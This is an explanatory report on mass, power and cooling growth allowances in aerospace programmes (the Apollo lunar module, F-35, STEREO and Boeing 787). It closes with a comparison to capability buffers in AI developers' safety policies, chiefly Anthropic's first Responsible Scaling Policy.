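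Charoenboonvivat's framework for nuclear power systems on the Moon or Mars replaces the flat 20 percent of NASA's sizing tool with a distribution for each subsystem. It works in three steps:

1. Engineers rate each component from 1 to 9 for technology readiness, where 9 is the most proven, and from 1 to 9 for the difficulty of the remaining development, where 9 is the hardest. The expected growth of a subsystem is the average of (9 − readiness + difficulty) / 18 over its components. A component with a readiness of 5 and a difficulty of 4 would get 8/18, or 44 percent.
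2. This percentage becomes the mean of a beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent.
3. A computer draws 10,000 random growth values for each subsystem and adds up the masses each time. The results show how likely the system is to exceed any given mass.

For a 40 kW design with a gas turbine, the sizing tool estimated 7,502 kg, including the 20 percent. The new method gives an average of 8,825 kg, with a standard deviation of 262 kg. For a second design, with Stirling engines, the estimate rises from 6,820 to 7,775 kg. Measured from the estimates before the 20 percent was added, average growth is about 41 percent for the first design and 37 percent for the second, close to what NASA's science missions experienced.

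That agreement is partly luck. Charoenboonvivat assumes the rating formula gives the average growth directly, and hasn't fitted the formula to past programmes. If every subsystem's score were 0.1 higher, the first design would gain about 620 kg.

The standard deviation is even more a matter of judgement. It depends on a shape setting for the beta curve. Charoenboonvivat sets this at 10, which gives a standard deviation of 262 kg. A setting of 2 gives 540 kg and a setting of 100 gives 82 kg, while the average hardly changes. The method also treats the subsystems as independent, although the size of the radiator depends on how hot the engine runs. If all six subsystems rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be about 590 kg.

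Charoenboonvivat says the probabilities are not yet suitable for decisions and proposes using historical growth to shape the curves. Until then, a precise-looking 80th percentile could mislead a project. The framework still shows which subsystems need attention better than a flat 20 percent allowance does, because it gives an unproven turbine more than a well-understood radiator.

### Mass growth and cost growth

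Estimators care about mass partly because many cost models use it. The simplest of these multiply a spacecraft's mass by a cost per kilogram, so a low mass estimate leads to a low cost estimate. Freaner and colleagues give low mass estimates as one reason for the cost overruns in the ten missions they studied, where costs averaged 76 percent above a baseline that already included reserves.

The National Research Council reports little to no correlation between mass growth and cost growth during development, both for 30 NASA missions as a whole and for more than 100 individual instruments.

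Heavier spacecraft can still cost more in general, but within a project, engineers can often trade mass growth for cost growth, or the reverse. A team with plenty of margin may accept a heavy bracket to avoid the cost of redesigning it. A team at its mass limit may pay for months of weight reduction and add almost no mass.

Mass also grew earlier than cost. In the ten missions, 72 percent of the mass growth had appeared by the critical design review, but only about a quarter of the cost growth had. Bitten found that the largest cost increases came during integration and testing, when teams try to get the finished hardware and software to work together. A healthy mass margin at the critical design review is therefore poor evidence that a project will stay within its budget.

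## Programmes that outgrew their allowances, and what they did

When a vehicle outgrows its allowance and margin, the project can cut weight, relax its requirements, raise the limit or accept lower performance, and projects often do more than one of these. The Apollo lunar module, the F-35B fighter, NASA's STEREO spacecraft and the first Boeing 787s show the drawbacks of these responses. All four are known for their weight problems, and histories rarely cover vehicles that stayed within their margins, so these examples can't show how often allowances are large enough.

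### The Apollo lunar module

Grumman built the lunar module, which carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface and back. In early 1965 it gained even more weight than the other Apollo modules, according to NASA's history *Chariots for Apollo*. Some changes that added weight were hard to refuse. For example, engineers put probes under the footpads to tell the crew when they were a metre and a half above the surface, because landing with the engine still running could damage the lander. The programme's managers had ordered that changes must correct design flaws, not improve the hardware, but this rule still allowed changes like the probes.

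In May 1965 Joseph Shea, who ran the Apollo spacecraft programme in Houston, persuaded his superiors to raise the lander's weight limit to 14,850 kg, including crew and equipment. NASA could do this because it had set the limit itself, as a share of what the rocket could send to the Moon. A June letter to Grumman covered both the new limit and a revised delta-V budget, so NASA was apparently also reconsidering how much manoeuvring the lander had to do.

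The higher limit didn't help for long. In June one engineer warned that it would be hard to keep the lander below it, and in August another wrote that the lander might get too heavy to do its job. In September Shea formed a Weight Control Board and headed it himself.

Grumman responded with two campaigns. In "Scrape", engineers looked for metal to shave off the structure. The larger campaign was the Super Weight Improvement Program, or SWIP, in which a dozen specialists led by the project engineer Thomas Kelly second-guessed the whole design. It was already 95 percent complete, so they had to reopen approved drawings. Grumman also pressed its subcontractors to make their parts lighter and NASA to keep the equipment it supplied within the specified weights.

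By early September, Scrape had saved 45 kg. By the end of the year, the two campaigns had removed 1,100 kg, about 7 percent of the new limit, and the lander had a comfortable margin again. One change replaced rigid heat shields with thin blankets of aluminium and plastic foil, which saved 50 kg and gave the lander its gold wrapping.

Many of the lighter parts were fragile and difficult to make. Machinists had to cut them into complicated shapes to remove all the spare metal, and Grumman first had to find suppliers willing to try. A speaker at one programme meeting said a man from manufacturing had tipped out a box of these thin, intricate fittings to explain why everything was late. Technicians then had to assemble and check the lander very carefully.

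NASA also considered removing a whole system from the lander. In March 1965 an engineer in Houston proposed replacing the rendezvous radar with an optical tracker, which would save 40 kg and 30 million dollars. NASA paid for work on both and told Grumman to design the lander for either. Donald Slayton, who managed the flight crews, preferred the radar because the tracker was worse at measuring distance and speed, which the crew needed to find their way back to the command ship. At the end of the year NASA was still planning a competition between the two.

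### The F-35B

The F-35 is an American fighter with three versions. The F-35A uses ordinary runways, the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers with catapults, and the F-35B takes off in a short distance and lands vertically. Extra weight causes the most trouble for the F-35B, because its engine and a large fan behind the cockpit have to hold up the whole aircraft when it lands. The Marine Corps also required it to take off from a ship within 550 feet.

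*WSARA 2009* (Arnold, Byun and colleagues, 2010), a study of the F-35's rising costs, reports that the government's 2001 cost estimate included 6 percent for growth in airframe weight. The airframes turned out 10 to 21 percent heavier than that estimate, depending on the version. If the estimate already contained the 6 percent, as the study's wording implies, total growth was about 17 to 28 percent. The final weights came from a 2008 database, so they include the savings from a large weight-reduction campaign. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, had started from an even lower estimate than the government's.

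The problem appeared in stages:

| When | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spring 2003 | First detailed estimate 35% over target |
| June 2003 | Within 10% of target after an eight-week rework |
| Early 2004 | F-35B expected to be about 1,000 kg over |
| April 2004 | F-35B nearly 1,360 kg over |
| June 2004 | F-35B about 1,500 kg over |
| September 2004 | 1,225 kg removed from the F-35B design |

The 2003 figures come from Warwick in Flight International, those for early 2004 from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35 Gets Real* (2004), and those for April from Smithsonian magazine's *Weight Watchers*. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2004), a less authoritative source, gives the June figure and a target empty weight of 30,697 lb (about 13,900 kg). These put the F-35B about 11 percent over its target weight.

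In 2003 Tom Burbage, who managed the F-35 programme at Lockheed Martin, told Warwick that first detailed weight estimates typically come out 20 to 25 percent over target. Spacecraft engineers start well below the limit. The Air Force schedule for satellites rates a project green at its preliminary design review if its basic mass is below about 83 percent of the allowable mass. At the same review, the F-35 was at about 110 percent of its target after the rework. That target wasn't a hard limit in the same sense, but the aircraft had no visible room to grow. Burbage said the team could now "go get the last 10%". A year later, the F-35B was still about 10 percent over its target.

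#### Why it was too heavy

Designers had estimated the F-35's weight largely from earlier aircraft, but a Lockheed Martin vice-president later told Smithsonian magazine that those techniques "just don't work with this family of airplanes". The F-35B has to fit weapons bays, a lift fan and its ducts inside the fuselage, because anything hung outside makes the aircraft easier to see on radar. The load-bearing structure has to go around them instead of taking the lightest path. Some of the excess weight was easier to fix. Software for sizing the structure had concentrated the wing loads on one frame, and in 2003 engineers spread them across four thinner ones.

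The programme had also accepted extra weight to save money. It used off-the-shelf parts and shared components between the three versions, many of them heavier than a single version would have needed. It planned to join the large sections with "quick-mate" joints to speed up final assembly, but Lockheed Martin dropped these in late 2003. Trimble, also in Flight International, puts the weight saving at about 360 kg, while Smithsonian magazine says the joints had added about 450 kg.

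The F-35B's weapons bay is the clearest case of adding weight too early. The F-35B had to carry two 1,000-pound bombs inside, and the other versions two 2,000-pound bombs. About a year into development, the programme gave the F-35B the larger bay too, though no requirement called for it, to make the versions more alike and reduce flight testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The F-35, Ready for Prime Time?* (2005) quotes Rear Admiral Steven Enewold, the programme's director, calling the return to the smaller bay "the linchpin" of getting the weight down.

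Lockheed Martin's earlier success with a demonstrator, the X-35, may have made the weight look less urgent. The X-35 had won the company the competition, and *X-35 Weight Control*, a paper presented to weight engineers, reports that its vertical-landing version had a "healthy weight margin". But the demonstrator only had to prove the propulsion and flying qualities.

#### The redesign

On 7 April 2004, Lockheed Martin stopped normal work on all three versions of the F-35 and asked everyone for ideas to cut weight. It received more than 2,000 that day. A team of 550 engineers then redesigned the aircraft. A single panel replaced the usual series of review boards, so each proposal got a decision in one sitting. Employees earned $50 for an accepted idea plus $50 for each pound it saved, and the company later raised these rewards to $100 and $500. One new engineer earned $13,000 for removing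 a power panel that weighed more than 20 pounds.

In September, five months after the stand-down, Lockheed Martin's *With Weight Issues Resolved, F-35 Focus Turns To Production* (2004) announced that 2,700 pounds had been removed. The average accepted idea saved about 6 pounds, so this took some 450 ideas. Improvements to the engine and its airflow gave extra thrust worth another 600 pounds, bringing the total to the 3,300 pounds reported in June.

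The company also asked the Pentagon to relax some requirements. The engineer who led the redesign said his argument was, in effect, "would you rather not have the program?" The Pentagon refused to lower the F-35B's 7 g turn requirement or to give up some fire-suppression equipment the engineers wanted to remove. It agreed to the smaller weapons bay, which still met the original requirement.

The Pentagon also accepted new assumptions about how much fuel an F-35B would have left when it landed vertically, which Trimble reports saved another 225 to 270 kg. Presumably the aircraft itself weighed the same, and engineers assumed it would land with less fuel. The saving is legitimate if pilots really will have less fuel aboard, but it works like a relaxed requirement because it reduces the landing weight the aircraft has to handle.

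#### The price

GAO, the U.S. Congress's audit office, reported in *Opportunity to Reduce Risks in the Joint Strike Fighter Program* (2005) that unexpected design work caused by the aircraft's weight had delayed development by about 18 months, adding $4.9 billion to its cost. The critical design reviews slipped by 16 to 22 months. The Marine Corps and the Air Force had to wait two more years for their aircraft, and the Navy one more year.

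Production also became more expensive. Arnold and colleagues attribute a 26 percent rise in the average cost per aircraft to the redesign, out of a total rise of 57 percent between 2001 and 2009. That 26 percent is about $16 million an aircraft in 2002 dollars, or some $39 billion for the 2,457 aircraft then planned. The redesign replaced parts meant to be cheap to make and undid plans for efficient assembly. Some of the increase may have had causes other than weight, since Arnold and colleagues didn't break down tooling and development costs in detail. They found that the initial error in estimating weight was "clearly" implicated, but couldn't determine how much it contributed.

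The same kind of growth can do little harm when a vehicle has performance to spare, as the F-35A did. In early 2004 it was on course to exceed its target weight by about 1,400 pounds. Major General John Hudson, then the programme manager, said the excess would reduce its combat radius from 660 to 640 nautical miles, still above the required 590.

That spare range later disappeared. In February 2012, a Pentagon council loosened the ground rules so that the F-35A could meet its minimum range, and lengthened the F-35B's permitted take-off run from 550 to 600 feet, according to *Pentagon relaxes two F-35 performance targets* (2012), a blog post relaying a report by Inside Defense. FlightGlobal later reported further reductions in required acceleration and turning, including 16 more seconds for the F-35B to accelerate through the speed of sound. The Pentagon's test office attributed the programme's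 changes to the F-35C's requirements to evaluations of the aircraft's performance and flying qualities, so weight may be only part of the reason.

The weight cut lasted better than many engineers expected. Lockheed Martin says it held the weight flat from October 2004 to May 2006, with a permanent office to police it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a company executive later credited the control boards and a rule that partner countries "have to pay to be different". In January 2012, the Pentagon's testers still called weight growth "a significant challenge" for the F-35B, according to AINonline (2012).

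### STEREO

NASA's STEREO mission consists of two nearly identical spacecraft that watch eruptions on the Sun, one from ahead of the Earth in its orbit and one from behind. A team of scientists described the first concept in November 1997. Freaner and colleagues compare it with the spacecraft that NASA launched in 2006:

| | 1997 concept | At launch | Multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mass with propellant, each | 211 kg | 630 kg | 3.0 |
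| Spacecraft without instruments, dry | 134 kg | 421 kg | 3.1 |
| Instruments | 69 kg | 149 kg | 2.2 |
| Average power | 152 W | 503 W | 3.3 |
| Data sent to Earth | 150 kbps | 720 kbps | 4.8 |
| Development time | 40 months | 70 months | 1.8 |
| Cost | $299 million | $551 million | 1.8 |

The instruments more than doubled in mass, and the spacecraft carrying them grew by an even larger factor, from 1.9 kg per kilogram of instruments in the concept to 2.8 kg at launch. At the concept's ratio, the heavier instruments would have needed a spacecraft of about 289 kg. The actual spacecraft was 132 kg heavier than that, which suggests that the concept had too little structure and equipment even for its own instruments. More data also required raising the transmitter's power from 20 to 60 W, which in turn required a larger power supply. The masses in the table leave room for about 8 kg of propellant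 in the concept and 60 kg at launch.

None of the usual allowances could have covered this growth. A 30 percent reserve would have allowed 274 kg for each spacecraft, and ESA's two 20 percent layers would have allowed about 304 kg. NASA would have needed a reserve of 199 percent.

Much of the growth probably happened before the formal schedules begin. STEREO was one of the ten missions in the previous section, which grew by an average of 43 percent from the start of preliminary design. If STEREO grew by that average, each of its spacecraft had an estimated mass of about 440 kg when preliminary design began, already more than twice the original concept. A project that followed the rules from then on would still have had a very different mission from the one NASA first planned.

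That early concept mattered because NASA used such studies to decide how many missions it could afford. The $299 million already included a 20 percent reserve. Independent estimators got a low cost when they used the concept's figures, but the same method predicted the final cost accurately when they used the figures at launch. The error was therefore in the 1997 mass and power figures, not in the cost model.

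NASA dealt with the extra mass by switching from the small Taurus rocket to the larger Delta II. The two spacecraft weighed 1,260 kg together at launch, compared with 422 kg in the concept, so ordinary weight-saving would not have been enough. Changing rockets raises the mass limit much more than Shea could for the lunar module, and engineers don't have to trim every part. A project can do this only if a larger rocket exists, someone will pay for it and the spacecraft isn't too far along to switch.

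Mass growth can't explain all of STEREO's extra $252 million and 30 months, because the mission also became more capable. Doubts about a tank in the Delta II rocket's second stage account for less than two of the 30 months. *Delta 2 Tank Worries Delay STEREO Launch* reports that NASA postponed the launch from 31 August to at least 18 October 2006 because of them.

### The early Boeing 787s

Boeing built its early 787 airliners overweight and sold them with reduced performance. Removing weight from a finished aircraft means taking the aircraft apart, so it can make sense to deliver it heavy and use lighter parts in later ones.

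The airline then has to carry the extra weight. In the first section's example, an airliner 5 percent too heavy when empty lost about 10 percent of its payload. The airline could instead keep the full payload and cut fuel from 26 to 23.5 percent of take-off mass, which would reduce range by about 11 percent if the plane burns all its fuel. An airline with short routes might hardly notice, but one that bought the plane for its longest route might have to leave seats empty on every flight.

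The first F-35A avoided most of this problem because it was only a test aircraft. Workers had begun assembling it before the redesign, and Lockheed Martin finished it without the weight savings. The extra weight mattered less than it would have in an aircraft sold to a customer, because nobody needed this one to carry a full load into combat, and it could still show engineers how the design flew.

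### What went wrong with the allowances

| Programme | Excess or growth | Main response | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar module | 1,100 kg removed | Raise the limit, then cut weight | Fragile parts that were slow and costly to make |
| F-35B | About 1,500 kg over target | Redesign and relax requirements | $4.9 billion and about 18 months |
| STEREO | From 211 to 630 kg each | Larger rocket | Part of an extra $252 million and 30 months |
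| Early 787s | Built overweight | Accept lower performance | Less payload or range |

The F-35's 6 percent allowance was too small, and the programme also added weight for a larger weapons bay and quick assembly joints before it had a reliable estimate. The second mistake seems easier to avoid. The first detailed estimate would have given a control board a strong reason to refuse the larger bay, which nobody required, but the programme approved it before that estimate existed.

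Officials also seem to have expected the growth. Elliott reports in *Close-air support variant of Joint Strike Fighter too heavy* that the Secretary of the Air Force told senators the weight problem was predictable. The Pentagon's comptroller said he knew of no aircraft in 50 years that hadn't gained weight. If so, the plan should have included the growth from the start, which would have made the aircraft look heavier and more expensive before anyone had approved it.

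STEREO's failure came earlier, in a concept estimate that left out much of the eventual spacecraft. A percentage allowance is calculated only from what the estimate includes, so it leaves out the same things. Comparing the concept's estimated mass with the actual masses of earlier solar observatories would probably have been a better check than any standard allowance.

The lunar module is harder to judge. *Chariots for Apollo* records the limit for 1965 but not the growth allowance behind it, so the allowance may have been too small or engineers may have used it up too early. The May increase clearly left too little room, since the first warning about the new limit came within about a month.

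### The rising price of a kilogram

The F-35's weight became harder to reduce as the design matured. In 2003 engineers cut the weight estimate from 35 to 10 percent over target in eight weeks, which used most of a four-month schedule reserve. Some of that reduction came from better estimating rather than a lighter aircraft. In 2004 hundreds of engineers spent several months removing 1,225 kg, about 9 percent of the F-35B's target weight, and the whole programme slipped by a year and a half.

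By 2005 the large savings were gone. Enewold had ideas for removing another 300 pounds, each saving perhaps 5 to 12 pounds, and wondered whether they would be worth $50 million, or about $370,000 per kilogram. That figure isn't directly comparable with the cost of the 2004 redesign, which comes to $4 million per kilogram if the $4.9 billion is divided by the weight removed from the F-35B. The $4.9 billion includes the cost of delaying an enormous programme and also paid for lighter versions of the F-35A and F-35C, while the $50 million was for a few more changes to a design that was already progressing again.

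Most of the 2004 cost therefore probably came from having to stop and replan, which a larger allowance might have avoided. By contrast, Lockheed Martin had paid its own employees just over $1.2 million in rewards for weight-saving ideas by February 2006. Good ideas were cheap even in 2004, but acting on them was expensive because so much of the aircraft was already designed.

Removing weight from the lunar module also became more expensive as the design progressed. In March 1965, replacing the radar was expected to save both weight and money. By the autumn, engineers were paying machinists to remove slivers of metal from parts whose drawings NASA had already approved. Grumman still removed 1,100 kg in about four months with the design nearly finished, so a late campaign can work. But it left the lander with thinner parts, and Enewold worried about a similar effect on the F-35. He said that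 until flight tests were over, he would wonder whether the weight cuts had removed some of the "good weight" that makes an aircraft last.

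## Room for growth after a vehicle enters service

A spacecraft's mass allowance ends at launch, because usually nobody can add anything to the spacecraft afterwards, and it gets lighter as it burns propellant. Its operators may still need the power and memory margins.

An aircraft may fly for decades after delivery, and it keeps gaining weight and electrical load. Mechanics rivet on repair patches, owners install new radios and sensors, and new software often needs a faster processor that gives off more heat. The buyer therefore needs a second allowance, for growth in service, which should still be intact when the development allowance reaches zero.

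### How buyers leave room

A buyer can allow for weight growth by specifying a structure and landing gear strong enough for a heavier aircraft than the first one delivered. For power, the Air Force's rule requires generators that can supply twice the first production aircraft's load. A buyer can also specify spare cooling, empty equipment bays and unused connectors. This spare capacity adds weight from the first flight, since a large generator is heavy even when half its output goes unused.

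Operators then need to know how much of the room is left. They keep a running total of the weight each modification adds, but that total leaves out moisture in the insulation, dirt, extra paint and badly recorded repairs. European rules therefore generally require airlines to reweigh each aircraft every four years, or every nine if they use an average mass for a group of similar aircraft. Suppose an aircraft weighed 20,000 kg four years ago and its records list 120 kg of additions since. If it now weighs 20,200 kg, it has also gained 80 kg that nobody recorded, or 20 kg a year. The operator can correct the total and plan for the same unexplained gain before the next weighing.

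A common rule of thumb for airliners is that empty weight rises by 0.1 to 0.2 percent a year and levels off about 1 percent above the delivered weight, though individual fleets may gain more or less. For the airliner in the first section, a 1 percent gain would reduce its payload by about 2 percent.

Military aircraft can gain much more, because their owners keep replacing the equipment inside them. A large modification requires a new assessment of every resource it uses. Suppose an aircraft has 300 kg of weight, 10 kW of generating capacity and 3 kW of cooling to spare, and its owner wants to add a 60 kg sensor that draws 4 kW. The sensor is well within the weight and power limits, but if nearly all its power turns into heat inside the aircraft, it needs about 1 kW more cooling than the aircraft has to spare. The owner has to add cooling, accept a weaker sensor or turn something else off.

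### The F-35 used its room before delivery

The F-35 ran short of cooling in this way, beginning during development. Its power and thermal management system takes compressed air, called bleed air, from the engine, cools it, partly with a liquid coolant, and circulates it around the electronics.

The engine's specification set aside 15 kW of bleed air for cooling, with some margin for future growth, according to Fick (2022), in *Statement of Lieutenant General Eric Fick*, his testimony to Congress as head of the F-35 programme. Aviation Week's *An Insider’s View Of Options To Fix The F-35’s Cooling Crisis* gives a similar figure for the heat that designers expected from the electronics, and shows how far demand has moved since:

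| Stage | Cooling needed | Multiple of first assumption |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original design assumption | 14 kW | 1.0 |
| Block 3F, the first full combat standard | up to 32 kW | 2.3 |
| Block 4 upgrades, as planned in 2023 | up to 47 kW | 3.4 |
| Upgrades envisioned for the 2030s | 62–80 kW | 4.4–5.7 |

Demand had therefore more than doubled before the Block 4 upgrades. Fick dates the first excess demand to the final stages of the original development and the early stages of Block 4. The aircraft's original designers used most of whatever margin the engine had for later users.

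According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023), Lockheed Martin discovered in 2008 that the aircraft's cooling system would need more air than the company had told the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, to provide. In 2013 Lockheed Martin asked for a change to the engine. Programme officials decided that a redesign would cost too much and take too long, and kept the engine knowing it would wear out faster.

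Poor forecasting may explain only part of the shortfall. Honeywell, which makes the cooling system, says that it and Pratt & Whitney worked to different bleed-air requirements, and that its own system originally qualified at 30 kW. If so, part of the shortfall came from a mismatch that someone could have found by comparing the two specifications. Honeywell has an interest in this explanation because it clears the company's own product. Lockheed Martin told BNN Bloomberg that the original specifications for the power system were written by a team that included Lockheed Martin, the engine makers and the government.

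The Air Force's doubling rule for electrical power starts from the load of the first production aircraft. Applied to cooling, it would double the 32 kW needed at Block 3F to 64 kW, enough for Block 4 and for the low end of the demand now forecast for the 2030s. Doubling the original 14 kW assumption would have given 28 kW, less than the aircraft needed at Block 3F. A service allowance based on an early estimate therefore has to cover the error in that estimate as well as later growth.

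### Paying with engine life

The engine could supply the extra air only by running hotter. Before GAO's 2023 report, the programme office estimated that this would shorten engine life by as much as 20 percent, an estimate that included the Block 4 upgrades. BNN Bloomberg reported that the hottest part of the F-35A's engine would need an overhaul every 1,600 flying hours instead of the specified 2,000. An aircraft that flies 8,000 hours would go through five intervals instead of four.

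GAO estimates the added cost over the programme's life at $38 billion, mostly from engine wear, or about $15 million for each of the 2,470 aircraft the Pentagon plans to buy. The F-35 could still fly and fight even though its specification called for too little cooling, so the programme could keep delivering aircraft and pay for the extra maintenance later. A spacecraft that is too heavy for its rocket can't be launched until the problem is fixed.

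The shortage may have reduced range too. The Heritage Foundation (2022) attributes a range loss of about 15 percent in all three versions to higher fuel use and weight. It was arguing for a new engine, and its figure doesn't separate the effect of cooling from that of weight.

### What Block 4 added

Block 4 adds new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare equipment to the F-35 to counter threats that appeared after the Pentagon set the aircraft's requirements in 2000. Programme officials told GAO that Lockheed Martin hadn't expected these upgrades to need more cooling when it proposed them. This is surprising because the company had known about the existing cooling shortage since 2008.

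The upgrades also make the aircraft heavier, which is a particular problem for the F-35B. More cooling would add further weight, so restoring one kind of spare capacity tends to use up another. Of the nine combinations of engine and cooling system that GAO compared using Pentagon data, eight were heavier than the current equipment. The exception kept the existing engine and made the smallest change to the cooling system. Several of the others would probably also need a larger electrical system or changes to how the aircraft cools its fuel.

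Some parts of the cooling system are much harder to enlarge than others. Matt Milas, who ran Honeywell's defence and space business, told Aviation Week that a stronger motor and sturdier valves could push the coolant fast enough to handle 47 kW. At 62 kW the pipes would be too narrow. They run through holes in load-bearing bulkheads, so fitting wider pipes means removing wing skins and enlarging the holes, which weakens the structure.

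A rough calculation supports Milas. If the coolant warms by the same amount, the heat it carries rises in proportion to its flow. In a fixed pipe with turbulent flow, pumping power rises with roughly the cube of the flow. Going from 32 to 47 kW would then take about three times the pumping power, 62 kW about seven times, and 80 kW almost sixteen times. The problem would have been small at the design stage, because a pipe needs to be only about 41 percent wider to carry twice the coolant at the same speed. Milas also had a commercial reason to favour the smaller upgrade, since it would keep much of Honeywell's system in place.

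### The remedies

The programme has chosen to upgrade the existing engine, choose a new or improved cooling system later, and reduce Block 4 in the meantime.

A completely new engine would have performed best, but the designs on offer didn't fit the F-35B, so the programme would have had to maintain two kinds of engine. The engine core upgrade replaces the hottest, most heavily stressed section of the current engine and fits all three versions. In 2023 officials considered it the only workable way to restore the F-35B's vertical lift as the aircraft gets heavier. Mechanics can install it during scheduled depot maintenance.

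According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the programme awarded Pratt & Whitney $1.3 billion in 2024 to reduce the upgrade's technical risks, and expects production to start in 2031. American Machinist's *Pratt Proceeding with F135 Engine Update* reports a further $240.7 million for work lasting until March 2028. Pratt & Whitney (2026) announced in September that the upgrade had passed a risk reduction design review, and called the design mature. Flash's *Νέα «καρδιά» για τα F-35*, a Greek news report, gives a date of around 2030 for flight tests. GAO had found in 2025 that two technologies for making the turbine blades were immature, so the tests will be better evidence of the design's maturity than the company's description.

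The cooling system is further behind. Lockheed Martin is studying the options under a $107 million contract and should present them in December 2026. Production would begin in 2033, the same year the programme expects to deliver equipment that needs the extra cooling, so any delay to the cooling system would probably delay that equipment too. The programme will have taken 25 years from discovering the shortage to producing a full replacement for the lost capacity.

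GAO reports that the programme has cut Block 4 to upgrades it can deliver by 2031 without the new engine or cooling system. That is five years after the original date for all 66 planned upgrades. Officials have postponed some of the rest and will drop others. Relaxing a requirement during development is the same response, but here the customers have already bought the aircraft.

Honeywell has also made smaller improvements. Janes reported that it planned to add 2 kW of cooling from 2024 on aircraft with newer computers, raising the original 30 kW to 32 kW. *Honeywell unveils 40kW PTMS upgrade to boost F-35 fleet cooling* (Singsit, 2026) describes a further 25 percent increase to 40 kW. Honeywell says this version could cut bleed air use by up to 41 percent and be ready by 2029. If so, it would relieve the engine before the larger upgrade arrives, though 40 kW is still less than the 47 kW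 once planned for Block 4.

Its rival, Collins Aerospace, is offering an 80 kW system. AirPro News' *Collins Aerospace Completes F-35 EPACS Altitude Testing* (2026) reports that the system finished altitude tests in August and that Lockheed Martin may choose between the candidates in 2027, somewhat later than GAO's date.

### How much room the next system needs

The study must now determine how much cooling to buy. The range under consideration is 62 to 80 kW, according to Wolfe (2026) in *F-35 Program And Lockheed Martin To Finish F-35 PTMS Analysis Soon*. Wolfe reports that a House of Representatives panel called "maximizing capability growth margin" for cooling critical because the Pentagon expects the F-35 to serve into the 2070s. In its draft bill, the panel asks for a report on the programme's needs by 15 December, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft NDAA Would Authorize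 Multiyear Buys for F-35, F-15EX*.

Past growth gives a rough idea of how long each size would last. The F-35 needed 32 kW when its original development ended in 2018, and under the 2023 plans it would need 47 kW by about 2028, which is growth of 3.9 percent a year. If delays push the 47 kW need back to 2033, as in the second row of the table, the rate falls to 2.6 percent.

| When demand reaches 47 kW | Yearly growth | 62 kW lasts until | 80 kW lasts until |
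|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2028 | 3.9% | 2035 | 2042 |
| 2033 | 2.6% | 2044 | 2054 |

Even the larger system would run out of capacity well before the 2070s. These dates depend on a growth rate estimated from only two points, and real demand rises in jumps when a new radar or jammer is added. Electronics could also become more efficient, although the F-35's record so far gives little reason to expect this.

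The buyer has to forecast what people will want from the aircraft decades from now, including equipment to counter threats that don't exist yet. Once the aircraft is finished, engineers know what it weighs, but they still know almost nothing about the sensors its owners will want in 2045, so the service allowance can't fall to zero by delivery as the development allowance does. It can shrink only as the aircraft approaches retirement, when fewer upgrades remain.

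Buying enough cooling today for the 2070s would also be a mistake, because every aircraft would carry the extra weight for decades and the forecast might be wrong. A cheaper approach is to size the parts that are hardest to replace for distant needs and leave the rest for later. A new aircraft would have wide coolant pipes and reinforced holes from the start, but a motor sized for the first ten or fifteen years. Owners of existing F-35s would have to pay to open up the structure. If they have to replace the pipes anyway, the case for 80 kW is stronger, because stopping at 62 kW could mean removing the wing skins again for the next radar.

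## Allowances for capability growth in AI developers' safety policies

An AI model's capabilities can also grow after its developer tests them. The developer compares the test result with a capability threshold, the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards. It may then train the model further, connect it to a web browser or give it more computing time for each task. Suppose the threshold is completing 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 35 percent in June. By December it might complete 55 percent, even if the developer has changed only the software around it.

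The June result may also have been too low. To bring out what a model can do, which developers call elicitation, testers need good prompts, tools and sometimes extra training of the model. If they do this badly, they miss abilities the model already has, much as an early mass estimate misses brackets and cable clamps. When a user later finds those abilities, the model appears to have become more capable.

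A capability buffer deals with both problems by making the developer act when a test result is still some distance below the threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 developers. Three of them, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, initially set numerical testing intervals but later dropped them.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

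Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, had the clearest numerical buffer (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without better methods. If a developer triples its computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold. Anthropic tracked effective compute through performance, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

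Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. The company promised to test for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

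Suppose that dangerous point is at 60 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 10. The remaining buffer depends on when the last test took place:

| Last test below the trigger | Next test | Further increase before the threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 units | 10 units | 6 times |
| 5 units | 20 units | 3 times |
| 9.9 units | 39.6 units | 1.5 times |

In the worst case, a model passes one test just below the trigger and has grown almost fourfold by the next. That leaves only a factor of 1.5 to cover three months of better fine-tuning, anything the testers missed, and training that continues during the tests. The policy's only stated reason for choosing six was that it is larger than four.

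It is also unclear whether the tests produced a sixfold buffer. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of passing, which leaves some room for better elicitation. The trigger was passing half the tasks. Anthropic called this a conservative way to implement the buffer, but offered no calculation linking half the tasks to a factor of six.

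The buffer was hard to find, even for interested readers. After Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models, a commenter on the company's reflections on its policy could only guess that the "yellow line" tests were meant to sit sixfold below the real threshold.

The policy's second allowance covered what other people might do with a stolen model. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if further training and other improvements could make it dangerous for less than 1 percent of its original training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million.

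If a test triggered, Anthropic would pause training unless it already had the next level's security measures in place. It could resume without them if it found that the test had been too conservative and the model wasn't close to dangerous. It would still have to write new tests and update the policy, and the update needed board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. The Air Force's depletion schedule for satellites has no fixed response like this, even to a red grade.

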